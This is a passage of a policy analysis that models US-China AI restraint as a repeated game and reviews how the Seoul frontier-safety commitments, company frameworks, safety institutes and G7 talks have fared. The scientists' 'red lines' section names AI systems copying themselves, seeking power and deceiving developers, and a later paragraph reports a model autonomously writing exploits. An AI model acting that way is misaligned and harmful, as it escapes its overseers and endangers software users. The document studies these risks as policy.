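Restraint has an expected value of 4p and racing 2 + p, where p is the probability that the other government shows restraint. Restraint is at least as good as racing when p is at least 2/3. At p = 1/2, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could still race because neither trusts the other enough.

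Racing alone might instead be worth 5, if the winner could expect a lasting military or economic advantage:

race: 5 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 3p

Restraint would then be at least as good as racing only if 4p were at least 2 + 3p, so p would have to be at least 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so racing is always the better choice in a single round. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described in A Coruña.

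Governments meet more than once, however, and can punish cheating. Suppose each round counts d times as much as the one before, where d is between 0 and 1, and that any cheating leads to permanent racing. A government that always restrains itself gets 4 in every round. One that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round:

restrain: 4 + 4d + 4d² + … = 4 / (1 − d)

cheat: 5 + 2d + 2d² + … = 5 + 2d / (1 − d)

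Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that restraint holds if 4 is at least 5 − 3d, so d must be at least 1/3. Even fairly impatient governments could meet this condition.

If cheating goes unseen for four rounds, the cheat gets 5 in each of those rounds before the punishment starts. The condition becomes 4 ≥ 5 − 3d⁴, so d⁴ must be at least 1/3 and d at least about 0.76.

### What the game implies for verification

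Whether an agreement lasts can depend on how quickly cheating is detected. If two governments have d = 0.7, perhaps because they see a 30% chance in each round that one side will win for good, permanent restraint is worth about 13.3 to each. Cheating is worth 9.7 if the other side notices after one round, but 14.3 if it notices after four. With three-month rounds, an agreement that would survive under quarterly inspections would fail if a secret training run could stay hidden for a year.

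Inspections must also be accurate. With a 10% chance of a false alarm in each round, the required d rises only from 0.33 to 0.37, but one would eventually end the agreement, after ten rounds on average. A milder punishment, such as racing for a few rounds and then trying again, would make false alarms less damaging but cheating more tempting.

Governments are poorly prepared for this kind of checking. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in how countries exchange information about risks. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help after an accident, but it would not reveal a secret training run. China's counterpart to the safety institutes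 could not easily fill that gap either, because the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that its main function in mid-2025 was to represent the country in international discussions.

Scientific evidence could also help, because whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5 depends partly on how dangerous leaders believe an untested model would be to their own country. If research persuaded them that the danger was high, they would need only enough trust to bring p above 2/3.

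### Objections to a game with two players

Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman rejected the idea of a single race in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026). Chan said American laboratories are competing with one another to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental task a person can. Chinese officials are more interested in using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. If the two countries want different things, the same four numbers cannot describe both. Edelman thought American officials often use the race to justify policies they want for other reasons.

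Companies also make many of the decisions that governments make in the game. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems. Its nearest competitors are American, so a promise of Chinese restraint would not have removed all the competitive pressure on it. The US government could restrain all American developers at once only by passing a law or using emergency powers.

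The United States and China also start from unequal positions. If both stopped today, China would give up the chance to close the US lead in computing power, so its leaders could reasonably value mutual restraint at less than 4. If they valued it at 2.5, d would have to be at least 5/6, or about 0.83, even if each side could detect cheating after one round.

Other countries and private groups also matter. The Netherlands controls the supply of essential chipmaking machines, and anyone can misuse an open-weight model that is already public. Chan warned Congress that an attacker could split a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company noticed the danger. He suggested that the two countries develop common safety protocols and share information about suspicious use while still competing. Governments could adopt these measures with much less trust than a limit on development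 would require, because neither country would have to give up its place in the race.

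## What summit pledges have achieved

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published the safety framework they promised in Seoul, and at least five of the twelve have since weakened theirs. California, New York and the EU have made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Governments have continued some joint work on testing methods and scientific reports, but the United States has participated less since 2025.

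### Which companies published a framework

The sixteen original signatories and the four that joined later had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish. Governments did not assign anyone to check whether they had, so nonprofit groups did.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American group that tests AI models, includes safety frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one before the Seoul summit. Most of the other nine published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit, so that deadline probably influenced them.

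Six signatories had published nothing by March 2025: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Inflection AI from the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its own devices. Zhang and colleagues counted eight signatories that broke the promise, which matches these six plus IBM and Samsung. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test and found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the commitments.

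### How good the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the Paris nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve documents from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The researchers derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises ("we will") earned more than optional ones ("we may consider"). The median total was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

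The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, so low scores were to be expected. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. Much of the shortfall is therefore a matter of choice. Only G42, for example, had a formal risk committee of senior managers, which any large company could set up. Loss of control is a harder problem. The median score for measures against it was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

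SaferAI graded what companies wrote in their frameworks, not whether they followed them. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third, so G42's score deserves some caution.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and no company did better than a C+ overall. One of the six categories was safety frameworks:

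| Seoul signatory | SaferAI score for its framework | Future of Life Institute grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

The two assessments agree on who leads, but they are not fully independent, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for this category. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. This may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had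 not published a framework, which it could have done without closing its models.

Companies have an uneven record on earlier promises too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their pledges to the Biden administration. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged about 41%. The companies that signed first also tended to score higher.

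### How companies weakened their promises

Two of the twelve companies rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. In February 2025 xAI had said it would let outside testers check its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" show such testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as a model that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It then removed the number and the dates, so the company decides what counts as "substantially" and outsiders no longer have a specific rate to try to check.

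Google DeepMind also began to allow itself to release a model if it added little risk compared with competitors' models. Several other frameworks contain similar clauses. They are reasonable for each company alone, since holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs.

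The best-known retreat came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. The old policy required matching safeguards when a model reached a certain level of ability, such as giving real help with biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the new version drops this promise. The old policy also required Anthropic to protect model weights against theft by foreign governments at a higher level of ability. Anthropic now recommends this protection to the whole industry but does not promise to provide it alone.

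Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies ended only after newer models had come out.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve without help from governments and competitors.

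The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because a declaration would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

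In exchange, Anthropic promised to report publicly on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, every three to six months. It also kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it as more honest than a promise the company would not have kept. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse and that Anthropic would largely be evaluating itself.

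The change is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's most important promise in Seoul, which was to hold back any model that remained too dangerous. But Anthropic followed the agreed procedure in giving up that promise, because the Seoul text allowed changes that a company explained publicly.

The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". But Google DeepMind added its clause about competitors in 2025, before Anthropic's change, so the dates only partly support this view. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they favour having the option to slow down or pause, but only if their main competitors, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

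### The network of safety institutes

The international network of safety institutes continued its joint tests after its founding meeting in November 2024. In the second exercise, Singapore's institute led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the grades AI systems gave the answers did not always match those of human reviewers. A health ministry in Kenya therefore cannot assume that a model is as safe in Kiswahili as it is in English.

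The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. All the founding members except the United States took part in the second and third exercises. The aim was to improve testing methods, so the results did not decide whether any company could release a model.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the omission. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the coordinator, while the United States, the first chair, remained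 a member. Both countries had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and the new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay.

The network changed its name, but its work did not change as much because the members had concentrated on testing methods from the start. They later met in Seoul and published a guide to good practice in evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents the guide along with open questions. The guide could matter most in the EU, whose AI Office is a member and has enforcement powers.

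China is still outside the network. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched its own initiative in Geneva and invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and expertise.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park is the summits' longest-running joint product. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 independent experts contribute to each edition. A panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on the drafts, but the writers decide the final text. They summarise the evidence and do not recommend policies.

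The United States, China and the EU all supported the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025. China and the EU also backed the second, in February 2026, but the United States declined to, as Bengio confirmed. This reversed the pattern of 2023 and 2024, when China was missing from most joint work on safety. American researchers still helped write the second edition.

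The second edition of the International AI Safety Report found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially and that methods of managing them were improving but insufficient. Two weeks later, governments in New Delhi agreed on a declaration that does not contain the word "risk". The report seems to have had little influence on recent summit declarations.

The report seems to have had more influence on people who write detailed rules. Experts at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said California's rules on reporting incidents draw partly on it, and that its main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and harm to society as a whole) also appear in Chinese AI law. The speakers were anonymous, so their account is hard to check, but it suggests a shared description of the risks can help even governments that do not negotiate with each other.

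### The Hiroshima process and the Évian summit

The G7 has tried to make companies' promises easier to compare. Its Hiroshima code of conduct, adopted in 2023, lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard set of questions about how they carry out these actions, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

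Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) describes the OECD's finding, drawn from the companies' reports, that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems. This is encouraging, but it relies on what Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the others chose to say about themselves.

Interest then stalled. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy group CAIDP, still counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026. Later that month the OECD launched a shorter version of the questions, mainly for small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026). This may increase the number of reports, but small companies do not build the most dangerous models.

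At their summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in any of their nine declarations. They invited the heads of AI companies, including Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented, but Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, notes that G7 leaders held a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

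The lunch took place five days after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, said he thought the consensus was that "we need something".

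G7 leaders committed to sharing data and working towards impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. They also wanted a G7 group of cybersecurity experts to exchange information about frontier models. Trump's government joined both commitments, although it opposes new global bodies. It seems more willing to cooperate on testing within a small group of allies that excludes China.

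### Agreements between Chinese and Western scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have reached more specific agreements than their governments have. Since October 2023 they have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private conferences. Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, are among the leading participants.

In Beijing in March 2024 the scientists agreed on five "red lines". No AI system should:

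- copy or improve itself without human approval and help
- take steps to increase its power unduly
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- be able to deceive its developers or regulators consistently about any of these dangers

At later meetings in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to make developers show that their systems are safe.

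The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 set three research priorities: measuring risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems already in use. It came out of a meeting in Singapore the month before, attended by more than 100 people, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. The Consensus argues that rivals can share some of this work without losing their lead, as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

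The summit pledges are not binding, and developers have probably already crossed the line they set on cyberattacks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working code to exploit them without human guidance. The meetings may still have influenced policy in China, where concern about extreme risks spread from scientists to political leaders. They also show that disagreement about the science is not the main obstacle to agreement between the United States and China.

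### Are voluntary pledges empty?

Critics can point out that eight signatories lack a proper framework and that the other twelve have vaguely worded ones. They can also point to the promise to pause, the strongest in the Seoul commitments, which companies abandoned as their models became more dangerous, just when that protection was most needed.

The pledges have had some effect. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it introduced in May 2025, and that some other companies adopted similar ones. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist and cost money to build and run.

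Defenders also argue that the pledges prepared the way for laws, and the evidence for this is stronger. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. The Seoul summit deserves only part of the credit, since Anthropic had published its policy eight months earlier. But the commitments made there helped spread such frameworks from three companies to twelve, and made it harder for the industry to argue that they were impractical.

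The laws share a weakness with the pledges. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. If the company writes that it "may" invite outside testers, it can choose not to without breaking a promise. The EU's code reduces this problem by naming dangers that developers must assess. Legislators could also set minimum standards for the tests.

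### Could middle powers act alone?

If the United States and China will not agree on rules, countries such as Canada, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea could start agreeing on them without the two powers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that his country was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and giant cloud companies.

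One proposal is to build more AI. At Évian, Gomez wanted democracies to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, and Macron promised more money for French companies in case cooperation failed. Building more AI would make the middle powers less dependent, but they have little computing power of their own, and it would add competitors to the race.

Middle powers could also cooperate on safety. Nine members of the network carried out the second and third joint tests without the United States, which shows that such cooperation is possible. Middle powers could go on to require the same safety tests before companies sell advanced models in their countries. A developer might give up one small market to avoid a test, but it would be much less willing to lose the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea at once.

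Sceptics doubt that the middle powers have enough influence. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the two leading AI powers leave little room for others. The hold on Anthropic's models supports this view, because foreign testers cannot examine a closed model once the US government has cut off access. The US could also respond to common rules with tariffs, which Trump has already threatened over digital laws. The middle powers also disagree, even within the EU, on whether to control frontier models.

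Middle powers could achieve most with open-weight models, which they can test without anyone's permission, and with products that companies want to sell in their markets. They could also share incident reports with each other. They have much less power over a model that an American or Chinese laboratory uses only internally, because its developer does not need access to their markets.
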